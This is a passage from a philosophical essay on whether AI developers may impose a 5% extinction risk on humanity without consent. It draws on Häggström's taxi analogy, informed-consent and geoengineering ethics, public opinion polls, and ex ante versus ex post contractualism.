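Impartial people can also have a stronger objection to the risk than people who favor humans. If AI successors would mostly live in misery, with s at −0.5, an impartial person would put the expected loss from a 5% extinction risk at 7.5% of the value of a good human future. Someone who gave AI suffering a tenth of the weight of human suffering would put it at 5.25% (own arithmetic), unless they added a penalty for the end of humanity itself.

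## Whether the people put at risk have to agree

Even if the gamble is a good bet, it may be wrong to make it with other people's lives without asking them. Häggström thinks the companies building advanced AI are risking people's lives without asking them.

### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström begins his 2025 paper with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest family members when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You decline. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who at the time was deciding whether to release GPT-5.

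Häggström thinks three differences between the cases give Altman an even stronger duty to hold back than the driver has. The passengers know the probability of a crash, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model. There is also far more to gain and far more to lose with AI. Finally, the driver asks the passengers first, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

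The first difference disappears if we assume a 5% risk, and the second is less favourable to Häggström than he suggests. A passenger with 40 years left who agrees to the jump gives up 146 days of expected life to save five minutes, which is about 42,000 times more than they gain (own arithmetic). In Bostrom's go/no-go model, the average person loses two expected years and gains about 1,290. Someone who counts only years of life should therefore refuse the driver and accept the AI gamble, even though the AI gamble is five times riskier.

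The third difference is the important one. Suppose everyone in the taxi has a fatal illness and the hospital across the canal will give away the only cure in ten minutes. The jump might now be an excellent bet, but the driver should still ask the passengers first. If he didn't, they could reasonably complain that he had risked their lives without their permission, even if the taxi landed safely.

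If two passengers agreed to the risk and the third didn't, the driver could stop and let the third one out. When a company launches an AI that might kill everyone, people who object can't avoid the risk.

### One patient's veto

In medicine, *informed consent* means that a patient who understands a treatment and its risks freely agrees to it. Agreement doesn't count if it results from ignorance, pressure or manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that this requirement lets a single non-expert veto what many expert physicians want. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery, but a surgeon can't operate on a patient who refuses, even if the surgeon is sure that the operation would add decades to the patient's life.

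A veto works well in a hospital because one patient's refusal doesn't stop others from accepting treatment. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, calls scale one of the most prominent differences between the two fields, since medical treatment typically involves only one patient. If each person independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing the AI gamble, the chance that all 8.3 billion people would agree to it would be about one in 4,000 (own arithmetic).

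Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that giving everyone a veto would in effect forbid any project that affects many people. Häggström adds that this would stop the technological progress behind much of the world's wealth. But Hansson also argues that anything less than a veto shouldn't be called "informed consent", because it leaves individuals with no right to opt out.

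Häggström accepts that the medical idea of consent is a poor fit for large engineering projects. He still thinks AI companies need collective consent from the population, obtained in a democratically legitimate way. He says they would need it even if nobody died, because successful AI would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society.

The veto problem shows that we can't require everyone's consent for every risk, since a person who blocks a railway over a one-in-a-million chance of dying is asking a lot of everybody else. But it doesn't show that consent is unnecessary for a risk as large as 5%. People who object to a 5% chance of being killed are asking for protection that we normally take for granted. No authority would license a factory that had a 5% chance of killing all its neighbours, however much they might gain from it.

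### Consent to changing the climate

Häggström thinks the closest comparison to AI in the literature on consent may be *geoengineering*, which means deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change. One proposal is to spray sulphate particles high into the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. This would affect everyone on Earth, including people who opposed it, and its effects could last for generations. Under the Oxford Principles, guidelines for governing geoengineering research, researchers should, where possible, notify and consult the people affected and ideally obtain their prior informed consent.

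In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong distinguishes three kinds of consent. *Explicit consent* is actual agreement to the decision itself. Getting it from everyone seems practically impossible, and people who don't exist yet can't give it. It is hard to see how consent could be informed when scientists are deeply uncertain about the effects, or voluntary when nobody can opt out. All these difficulties apply to AI too.

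*Implied consent* is agreement that we infer from people's choices in similar situations. On this view, people who accept one technology have in effect accepted another that is equally risky. But people accept far higher risks in surgery than on a flight, so an advocate of the gamble could compare it to surgery, while an opponent could compare it to a flight. Wong objects that people's values may change over time or differ between areas of life. He also worries that the experts who choose the comparison would end up deciding for everyone else.

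Using a chatbot to write a letter is weak evidence that someone consents to the gamble. They may know nothing about the company's plans for superintelligence, and their neighbour who has never used a chatbot would face the same 5% risk.

*Hypothetical consent* depends on what people would agree to under suitable conditions. It is the easiest kind to apply because it doesn't require asking anyone, but that also makes it doubtful as a form of permission. It is better understood as a way to justify a risk without actual consent.

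Wong argues that the choice between the three depends on what kind of political system one favours, and he leaves that choice open. People who want citizens to take part directly in decisions tend to demand explicit consent, while people who favour representative democracy may be satisfied if legitimate institutions decide.

He also distinguishes the legitimacy of a decision from the justification owed to each person it puts at risk. A fair vote might make the decision legitimate without providing that justification. A woman who was outvoted could accept that the vote was fair and still ask why she should face a 5% chance of being killed.

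### Majorities, elections and governments

In his 2026 response, Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper contains "not a word about consent" and calls the omission shockingly elitist. Bostrom did touch on consent in an online reply to a critic. Häggström admits that requiring everyone's agreement would be "a bit much" and instead asks for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population".

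If 60% of the world agreed to the gamble, the other 3.3 billion people would still be put at risk without their agreement, and a 5% risk would mean 166 million expected deaths among them (own arithmetic). The table compares a worldwide majority with other ways to make the decision.

| Who decides | Dissenters | Children | Future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every adult, with a veto | Any one of them can stop the launch | Safe if any adult refuses for them | Safe if any adult refuses for them |
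| A worldwide majority of adults | Lose the vote and share the risk | Depend on how adults vote | Depend on how adults vote |
| Voters in one country | Lose the vote, or have none if they live abroad | Depend on how adults in that country vote | Depend on how adults in that country vote |
| Representative governments | Can appeal to courts and legal rights where these exist | Can have legal protection | Can have legal protection, if today's lawmakers want it |

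Parents normally consent to medical treatment for their children but are supposed to choose what is best for the child. In the timing model, a healthy child in a rich country gains from waiting while AI is getting safer, but a grandparent may need AI immediately. A parent who votes for an immediate launch to save the grandparent is accepting extra risk on the child's behalf. Adults are older on average than the whole population, so if everyone voted selfishly, an adult electorate would choose an earlier launch than one that included children.

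No procedure can obtain consent from people who don't exist yet. Imagining what later generations would say doesn't help either. If the launch succeeded, they would probably be glad we took the risk, and if it failed, nobody would be alive to object. But people born after a safer, later launch would probably be glad we waited.

Häggström wants democratic elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and a well-informed electorate, and he says we have neither. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters before the American elections of November 2026, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). This supports his claim that AI risk is not central to campaigns. A candidate elected for their promises on taxes or immigration can hardly claim that voters agreed to the gamble.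 Americans also make up only about 4% of the people it would put at risk.

Representative government avoids the need to ask everyone directly. Wong describes Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer's proposal that decisions on geoengineering are legitimate if they come from legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. No existing institution represents all of humanity in this way. An agreement between many governments would come closer than a decision by one company, though some of those governments don't answer to voters.

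Many people might be willing to delegate the decision. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey in which Americans ranked who should determine the course of advanced AI, putting international scientific organisations first and national government agencies a close second. But voters usually control their representatives by removing them after a bad decision, which would be impossible if the gamble failed, so they would have to exercise that control before the launch.

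### People who die waiting

Supporters of the gamble can reply that delay is also imposed on people without their consent. About 62 million people die each year, and if AI could have saved them, their lives were at stake too. A cancer patient who dies during a two-year pause may never have agreed to it. If launching AI requires everyone's consent because lives are at stake, delaying it seems to require the same consent.

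This is a good reply to anyone who wants to give everyone a veto. If each person could veto both the launch and the delay, neither would be allowed, so one of them must be permissible without everyone's agreement. Häggström's position depends on waiting being the option that doesn't need everyone's agreement.

The most common reason to treat waiting differently from gambling is that killing seems worse than letting die. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy person to give their organs to five dying patients, even though five deaths are worse than one. Developers would have caused everyone's death if the gamble failed, whereas by waiting they would have failed to prevent deaths from disease and old age.

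The expected death toll of a 5% extinction risk equals about six and a half years of ordinary deaths, so if killing and letting die are equally bad, that is the longest delay worth accepting to remove the risk completely. If causing a death is twice as bad as failing to prevent one, the limit rises to 13 years, and if it is ten times as bad, to 65 years (own arithmetic). The distinction can therefore justify a much longer delay, but it can't justify waiting forever unless killing is infinitely worse.

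In the organ case, a healthy person loses their life so that others can live, whereas nearly everyone exposed to the 5% risk would also have a chance of a much longer life. The gamble is therefore more like operating on a patient for their own good. But a surgeon still needs permission if the patient is awake and able to answer. Doctors can treat an unconscious patient in an emergency because they can't ask, but most of humanity can be asked, even if asking everyone would be slow and expensive.

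A government that bans a launch also seems to do something worse than a company that postpones its own, because it stops somebody else from helping people rather than just failing to help them. A man who blocks the road so that an ambulance can't reach a patient does more than let the patient die. But a police officer may stop an ambulance from driving along a crowded pavement, because the patient's strong claim to help doesn't include a right to have the driver endanger everyone on the way.

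The comparison makes the ban look a little better than it is, because most people could gain from AI, while the pedestrians have nothing to gain from the ambulance. A ban may remove the only chance of survival for someone close to death. People who support a delay should take that objection seriously, and could partly answer it by spending more on ordinary medicine and on safety work that would shorten the wait.

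Ageing doesn't require our consent, because nobody imposes it on us. People would choose to impose an AI ban, so it needs at least the legitimacy we expect of other laws, but not everyone's agreement. A drug regulator can refuse to approve a dangerous medicine without asking every patient who might want it. Regulators can sometimes let dying patients try an experimental drug at their own risk, but a dying person can't take the AI gamble without putting everyone else at risk too.

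Humanity can still launch AI after a year's delay but can't undo extinction, so some will say that waiting should be the default. For someone who dies during that year, though, the delay is as final as a launch that causes extinction.

A similar dispute exists over solar geoengineering, which critics say must not go ahead without the consent of states and their citizens. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that this requirement can be overridden, citing the worsening climate crisis and the slow response to it.

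An emergency could justify the AI gamble in the same way if, for instance, another danger were about to kill far more than 5% of humanity and only AI could stop it. Preventing deaths from ordinary causes is a weaker justification because waiting could make AI safer. A doctor who can make an operation much less dangerous by waiting a month has little excuse for doing it today without asking. This supports only a temporary delay, though. A permanent ban would leave everyone now alive to die of ordinary causes, so people who want to live much longer would have a much stronger complaint about not being asked.

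### What people say they want

A reader of Häggström's response to Bostrom wrote that he would "absolutely accept" a 1% risk and would seriously consider 20%. Häggström answered that people should at least be asked for permission "before we set the world on fire". The reader agreed that it would be nice to ask, but warned him not to take the result of a referendum for granted and pointed out that most decisions in history were made without consent or a vote. That history makes it reasonable to expect that this decision will be made the same way, but it doesn't justify doing so.

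Opinion polls are the closest thing we have to such a referendum, and most cover only the United States. They show considerable opposition to superintelligence. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building it. The communications firm Bryson Gillette ran the survey in September 2026 and defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. About 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

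The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Of these, 64% thought nobody should build superhuman AI until there is proof that people can control it safely, or that nobody should ever build it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. AI with a 5% risk of causing extinction would hardly count as safe, so most of the 64% would presumably reject the gamble if they meant their answer literally.

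Support for a ban was higher still in a September 2026 poll by Data for Progress. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported a bill proposed by two left-wing members of Congress, and 25% opposed it. The bill would temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently prohibit superintelligence. The poll combined the two measures, so it doesn't show how many people would support a permanent ban by itself.

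The results are less one-sided when the choice is between pausing and continuing. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey of 2,064 American adults for Politico, also from September 2026. In it, 48% supported a pause to reduce the risks, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know. But 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, so some people who see such a risk don't want a pause or are unsure.

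The Politico survey also covered five other countries. A second-hand Russian account, 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, gives figures of 51% for Britain, 50% for Canada, 48% for France and 45% for Germany. It describes these as the share of people worried about uncontrolled AI, but its American figure of 47.7% matches the share who wanted a pause, so the others probably measure support for a pause too. All six countries are rich and Western, so the results are little evidence of opinion in India, China or Nigeria, where many more of the people at risk live.

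Many Americans seem to want AI later and safer rather than never. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly. The title of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarises its poll as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. That statement was about AI in general, so someone could disagree with it and still oppose superintelligence.

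The AP-NORC poll also found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or over. The timing model would predict this if people were thinking about their own survival, since the young have more time to wait. But the young may instead be more worried about their jobs or how AI affects their relationships.

None of these results measures how large a risk of extinction people would accept. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes fairly close, finding that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. But someone can be concerned about a 5% risk and still think it worth taking, just as most patients are concerned before an operation they have agreed to.

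### What a poll can stand in for

A poll can more easily show that people haven't consented to a risk than that they have. If a company claimed that the public had accepted the gamble, the surveys would be good evidence against it, at least for the United States. A poll in which 70% said yes would be weaker evidence of consent, because answering a pollster doesn't commit anyone to anything, many respondents will have thought about the question for only a few seconds, and the other eight billion people wouldn't have answered.

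Wording also affects the results. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults a more neutrally worded version of a YouGov question about pausing some AI research. It found 51% support, slightly less than YouGov had found. A difference that small matters when the decision requires a majority.

Better information might change people's minds, but it isn't clear in which direction. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people who knew more about AI tended to see both its benefits and its dangers, and they wanted tighter safeguards. This is some evidence that the opposition doesn't come only from ignorance. Still, a yes-or-no question lets even well-informed people only accept or reject a proposal that somebody else wrote. They might reject a launch at 5% risk but accept one at 1%, or accept a launch only if everyone were guaranteed access to the new medicine.

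The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Both conditions have to be met, so public support for the gamble would not be enough if scientists still put the risk at 5%. The letter can't show what the public wants, because its signers selected themselves and aren't a representative sample.

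Like Häggström, the letter's supporters put the burden on those who want to build. Who bears it matters a great deal when opinion is as divided as in the Politico survey. If launching AI requires a majority, 31% is far too little, but if a pause requires one, 48% isn't enough either and development continues.

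## Whether the risk can be justified to each person

A developer who can't get eight billion people to agree to the gamble might still try to justify it to each of them. The developer could tell each person that they were going to die anyway, and that AI gave them far better odds of a long life. If that justification were good enough for everyone, the launch might wrong nobody, even though nobody had agreed to it.

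### Paying for a risk

Robert Nozick judged what a state may do mainly by whether it respects individual rights (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*). In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself counts as a violation. If any chance counts, nobody may drive past a pedestrian or light a stove in a block of flats. A fixed threshold would permit such everyday activities, but a reckless driver could stay just below it every day and still be quite likely to kill a neighbour within a few years. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, notes that many philosophers believe we have a right not to be put at risk, but that attempts to define this right run into "notorious puzzles".

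Nozick considered letting people impose risks on others as long as they compensate anyone they harm. McCarthy holds in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* that some risks are permissible only with consent and others without it, and that in at least some cases a person who imposes a risk must compensate the victim. Money can make up for a broken window, but it can't compensate someone who has died, and extinction would also leave no developer to pay it.

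No company could afford to compensate people for the risk in advance. Jones values the life of a 40-year-old American at $10 million, so compensation for a 5% chance of death would be $500,000 per person. Paying every American that much would take about six years of the country's entire output (own arithmetic). Anyone who defends the gamble as a fair deal therefore has to treat the transformed future itself as the compensation.

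### Good odds for each person

Under *contractualism*, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is right only if it can be justified to each person. Roughly, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. People can object only on their own behalf, and their objections can't be added together. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives the example of choosing between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. A contractualist saves Ann because her complaint is stronger than that of any person with a headache.

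It is harder to judge whether a risk can be justified to each person when nobody knows who will be harmed. The philosopher Johann Frick judges a risk *ex ante*, by each person's prospects beforehand. In an example from his *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.

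Rüger considers the choice for a single child. If a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to her and the risky one is worth 9.99. The same is true for every other child, so we can tell each of them, including the thousand or so who will die, that we did what was best for them given what we knew. With a 5% risk of death, the risky vaccine would still be worth 9.5 (own arithmetic).

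The AI gamble seems to pass the same test. In Bostrom's go/no-go model, it raises the average person's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,330.

### The people who are actually harmed

Other contractualists judge a risk *ex post*, by who is harmed in the outcome. With a million children, the risky vaccine is practically certain to fail at least one of them. That child's complaint about dying is stronger than any child's complaint about a paralysed leg, so on this view we should choose the vaccine that paralyses one leg of every child.

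Scanlon took the ex post view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Suikkanen explains one of his reasons in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019). A rule that forced a few randomly chosen people into painful and dangerous medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects beforehand, because we would all gain from the research and would probably not be chosen. The rule would still be wrong. Frick answers that an act has to be justifiable at every stage. Once the experiment starts, the doctors know which person they are hurting and can no longer tell her that the experiment is in her interest.

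The ex post view also has an awkward consequence, since judging only by outcomes could mean forbidding driving altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* gives the example of Bob, who benefits all his life from living in a city with cars until a careful driver accidentally kills him. Looking back, he would have been better off if nobody had been allowed to drive, and in a large city someone will always end up like Bob.

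According to the abstract of *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013), Scanlon departs from his earlier work by arguing that we should "sometimes" judge a risk of harm ex ante. Rüger notes that Scanlon credited an early version of Frick's article.

Rüger thinks contractualists should stay with a version of the ex post view. Suppose a third vaccine is certain to fail a thousand of the million children because of their genes. If the doctors know which children, Frick would reject it in favour of the vaccine that paralyses a leg. But if a computer fault wipes the test results, each child's risk goes back to 0.1%, and Frick has to allow it. The same thousand children die either way, and Rüger can't see why losing the test results should make the vaccine acceptable.

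Suikkanen tries to combine the two views by letting people complain about both the harm they suffer and the risks they are exposed to. If a man plays Russian roulette on his neighbour and the gun doesn't fire, the neighbour still has a complaint. On this view, people could object to the AI gamble even if it succeeded. Their complaint would be much weaker than a complaint about being killed, and 1,400 years of healthy life might well outweigh it, but the developer couldn't dismiss it just because everything had turned out fine.

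### Everyone at 5%, or one person in 20

The difference between these views matters most when the same risk to each person can lead to very different outcomes. Suppose the world has eight billion people. In case A, launching AI has a 5% chance of killing all of them. In case B, it is certain to kill 400 million people, chosen by lot. Everyone who survives gets the transformed future.

| | Case A | Case B |
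|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 5% | 5% |
| Expected deaths | 400 million | 400 million |
| Chance that nobody dies | 95% | None |
| Chance that humanity ends | 5% | None |

On Frick's ex ante view, the two launches are equally easy to justify because each person has the same prospects in both. They are also equal from the person-affecting standpoint if we only add up expected years of life.

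From the impartial standpoint, case B is far better because only case A can end humanity. Case B's 7.6 billion survivors would be about as many people as were alive in the late 2010s, and they could have descendants for as long as the Earth or the stars could support them. Someone who takes the species-relative standpoint would prefer case B for the same reason. If AI successors flourished after our extinction, that person would still prefer case B, but an impartial person might see little difference between the cases.

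The ex post view tends to favour case A. In case B, we know that some people will be killed, and their complaints count in full. In case A, there is a 95% chance that nobody will be killed, so some ex post contractualists would give a complaint about being killed only 5% of its full weight. Others refuse to discount complaints and would reject both launches if there were an option that killed nobody.

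Because complaints aren't added together across people, killing 400 million people by lot is no harder to justify than killing one. Someone who discounts complaints by the chance that anybody will have them should therefore prefer a 5% risk of extinction to the certain death of a single person. This is very hard to believe, which suggests that considering only the strongest individual complaint isn't enough when everyone might die.

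Still, there is some reason to think that launching in case B treats people worse than launching in case A. Ossenkopp (2026), in *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them*, imagines a vaccine that saves people from losing a finger but kills anyone with a certain gene. Exactly ten people in a large population have the gene, and nobody knows who they are. The vaccine improves each person's prospects if the population is large enough, but Ossenkopp argues that this hides a conflict of interest between those ten and everyone else. Case B contains the same conflict on a much larger scale, because the launch is good for 7.6 billion people and fatal for 400 million. In case A, everyone lives or dies together.

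Frick's requirement that every stage be justifiable also distinguishes case A from case B if people have to carry out the killing in case B after the lottery, because they would be killing named people who had already lost. In case A, the launch could be the last human decision, made while everyone still faced the same odds.

It may also matter where the 5% comes from. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting a person's complaint by the objective risk they face, not by our ignorance of the outcome. A fair lottery held after the decision might give everyone a real 5% chance of losing. But whether an AI will kill us may already be settled by how its developers built it, just as the laws of physics had settled before the Trinity test whether the atmosphere could ignite. The 5% would then reflect only our ignorance. If the AI were lethal, everyone would have been doomed from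 launch and, on this view, would have an undiscounted complaint.

### Bostrom's footnote 21

The same contrast underlies a dispute on the online forum LessWrong. Bostrom uses "P(doom)" for the probability that AI causes human extinction. He adds in footnote 21 that it could more generally stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies when superintelligence is launched.

One reader thought this undermined much of his argument. If a 97% risk of extinction can increase life expectancy, then so can killing 97% of people to give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. The two are equivalent under the go/no-go model. Most people would find the killing abhorrent, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the extinction gamble is worse, because the surviving 3% could rebuild. The reader concluded that people should accept the gamble only if they were entirely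 selfish or were also willing to accept the killing.

The reader had tried to remove other differences between the two deals. If fairness required equal risks, a lottery could pick the victims. If separating families and friends seemed cruel, the lottery could pick them in groups.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching would increase life expectancy at risks of up to 97%, and was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. It leaves out how benefits are distributed and the possibility that people value each extra year less than the one before. He added that a random lottery would equalise people's chances but lead to extremely unequal outcomes, which some people care about. He also thought there might be reasons to distinguish killing people from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results were equally good.

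The reader answered that the later models have the same problem at lower risks. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's timing model is when it reaches 32%. If that figure is treated as a share of the population instead of a probability, launching means killing about a third of humanity.

Bostrom's point about unequal outcomes is the better of his two replies. Case B is appalling largely because some people are killed while others get much longer lives. Case A doesn't have that inequality, but it might leave no one alive. So case A can be worse for the future of humanity without doing the same injustice to individuals, and our horror at case B doesn't automatically apply to it. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing progress is less helpful to a developer. It may support a government's decision not to ban AI, but a company that launches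 a dangerous system is doing more than allowing progress.

But the reader is right that the model is limited, because a calculation that gives the same answer for a shared risk and for mass killing can't show that either is permissible.

### Better odds than what?

One argument for the gamble is that it gives everyone a longer expected life and therefore wrongs no one. This is fairly convincing if the alternative is never building AI. Even a child with 80 years left would live longer on average with just a one in 300 chance of getting the new medicine (own arithmetic).

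But a longer expected life isn't always a better prospect, for example to someone who takes the "full cup" view. The argument also leaves out any concern for humanity's survival.

Frick's argument is much weaker if waiting is an option. Under its principle, we should choose an option if it gives every person better prospects than *every* alternative. If AI could be launched later at a lower risk, the principle supports launching today only if doing so gives everyone better prospects than waiting, as well as better prospects than never launching.

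Suppose a five-year delay would cut the risk from 5% to 1%. A healthy 20-year-old would lose about 56 expected years of life if AI were launched today instead. An 80-year-old with a 5% yearly chance of dying would lose about 250 by waiting, and a patient certain to die during the delay would lose more than 1,300 (own arithmetic). The young have grounds to object to launching and the old to waiting, so we can no longer argue that the gamble is best for everybody and therefore wrongs no one.

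A contractualist then has to compare their complaints, and the result can be worse for the young. If we measure complaints in expected years of life and never add them up, the dying patient has the strongest one. Contractualism, which is meant to protect individuals from being sacrificed for the majority, would then require us to launch today for that one patient, even if billions of others would be safer waiting.

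Ossenkopp describes a version of the ex ante view that avoids this by adding up all complaints above a certain strength. If a complaint of 56 years is strong enough to count, waiting is better when there are more than about four and a half healthy 20-year-olds for each 80-year-old, or more than about 24 for each patient who would die during the delay (own arithmetic). Another way to avoid it is to treat being killed as a stronger complaint than not being saved, even when fewer years are at stake.

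### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson, who worried that giving everyone a veto would stop any large project, has suggested another test. He thinks people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. For example, drivers endanger me and I endanger them when I drive, but we all benefit from being able to travel. I have to benefit from the system as a whole, not from each car that passes my house.

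The AI gamble is a less equal exchange. A few companies would put eight billion people at risk, while hardly any of those people impose a comparable risk on the companies. The developers would face the same 5% risk as everyone else, which makes the gamble somewhat fairer, but they could also gain profits and power that a farmer in Malawi would not.

The risk would be easier to justify to each person if the developers guaranteed everyone access to the new medicine and shared the wealth widely. They would struggle to call the exchange fair if a short delay could bring the same benefits at a much lower risk, because people would then be taking on the extra danger mainly because someone else was in a hurry.

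A fair system could also include compensation, at least when a failure leaves survivors. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists can't explain why victims of risky but useful practices are owed compensation. If the risk was justified to a person beforehand, it is unclear what complaint they have when it goes wrong. If so, ex ante contractualists couldn't explain why the families of the 400 million people killed in case B should be compensated, since those people had good odds beforehand.

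### People who want no part of it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who rejects modern life and lives under a flight path. Nobody consulted him about the flight path, and debris from an aeroplane kills him. Unlike Bob, Jeb gains nothing from air travel, so he has a complaint even before the accident.

One reply is that Jeb's tastes are too unusual to count. Contractualists generally ask what people in someone's position have reason to want, and most people have reason to want air travel. But Jeb has thought carefully about how to live, and calling him unreasonable is hardly respectful. According to the encyclopedia, a better reply is that he benefits from a society in which people are free to live by their own values, even when this exposes others to small risks, because that same freedom lets him farm as he likes.

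This answer depends on the risk being small. A 5% risk of extinction is far larger than the risk Jeb faces from passing aeroplanes, and it threatens his whole community too. His way of life might also be impossible in the transformed future. Even if developers could guarantee that he could keep living as he does, he would lose two of his remaining 40 years on average. Without that guarantee, he would lose something he values even if the launch succeeded.

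Other people might want the transformed future but think a 5% risk is too high. Scharding (2020) objects that attitudes to risk differ, so some people could reasonably reject the risk limits contractualists propose, and suggests using the population's average attitude instead. That gives cautious people some influence, but those more cautious than average would still face a risk they reject. Contractualists can dismiss someone who refuses to let anybody drive as unreasonably timid, but they would find it much harder to dismiss someone who refuses a one in 20 chance of death.

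These objections don't settle the matter on their own, because people who want the longer life have complaints too. If society forgoes AI to satisfy Jeb, the average person gives up about 1,290 expected years so that he can keep two. Measured in years, his complaint is far weaker than theirs. To make it stronger, he has to argue that being exposed to a risk of death for a future he never wanted is worse than missing a benefit of any size. Many people would agree with him if the risk were 5%, but if it were one in a million and his farm were left alone, he would have little more to complain about than he has with the aeroplanes.
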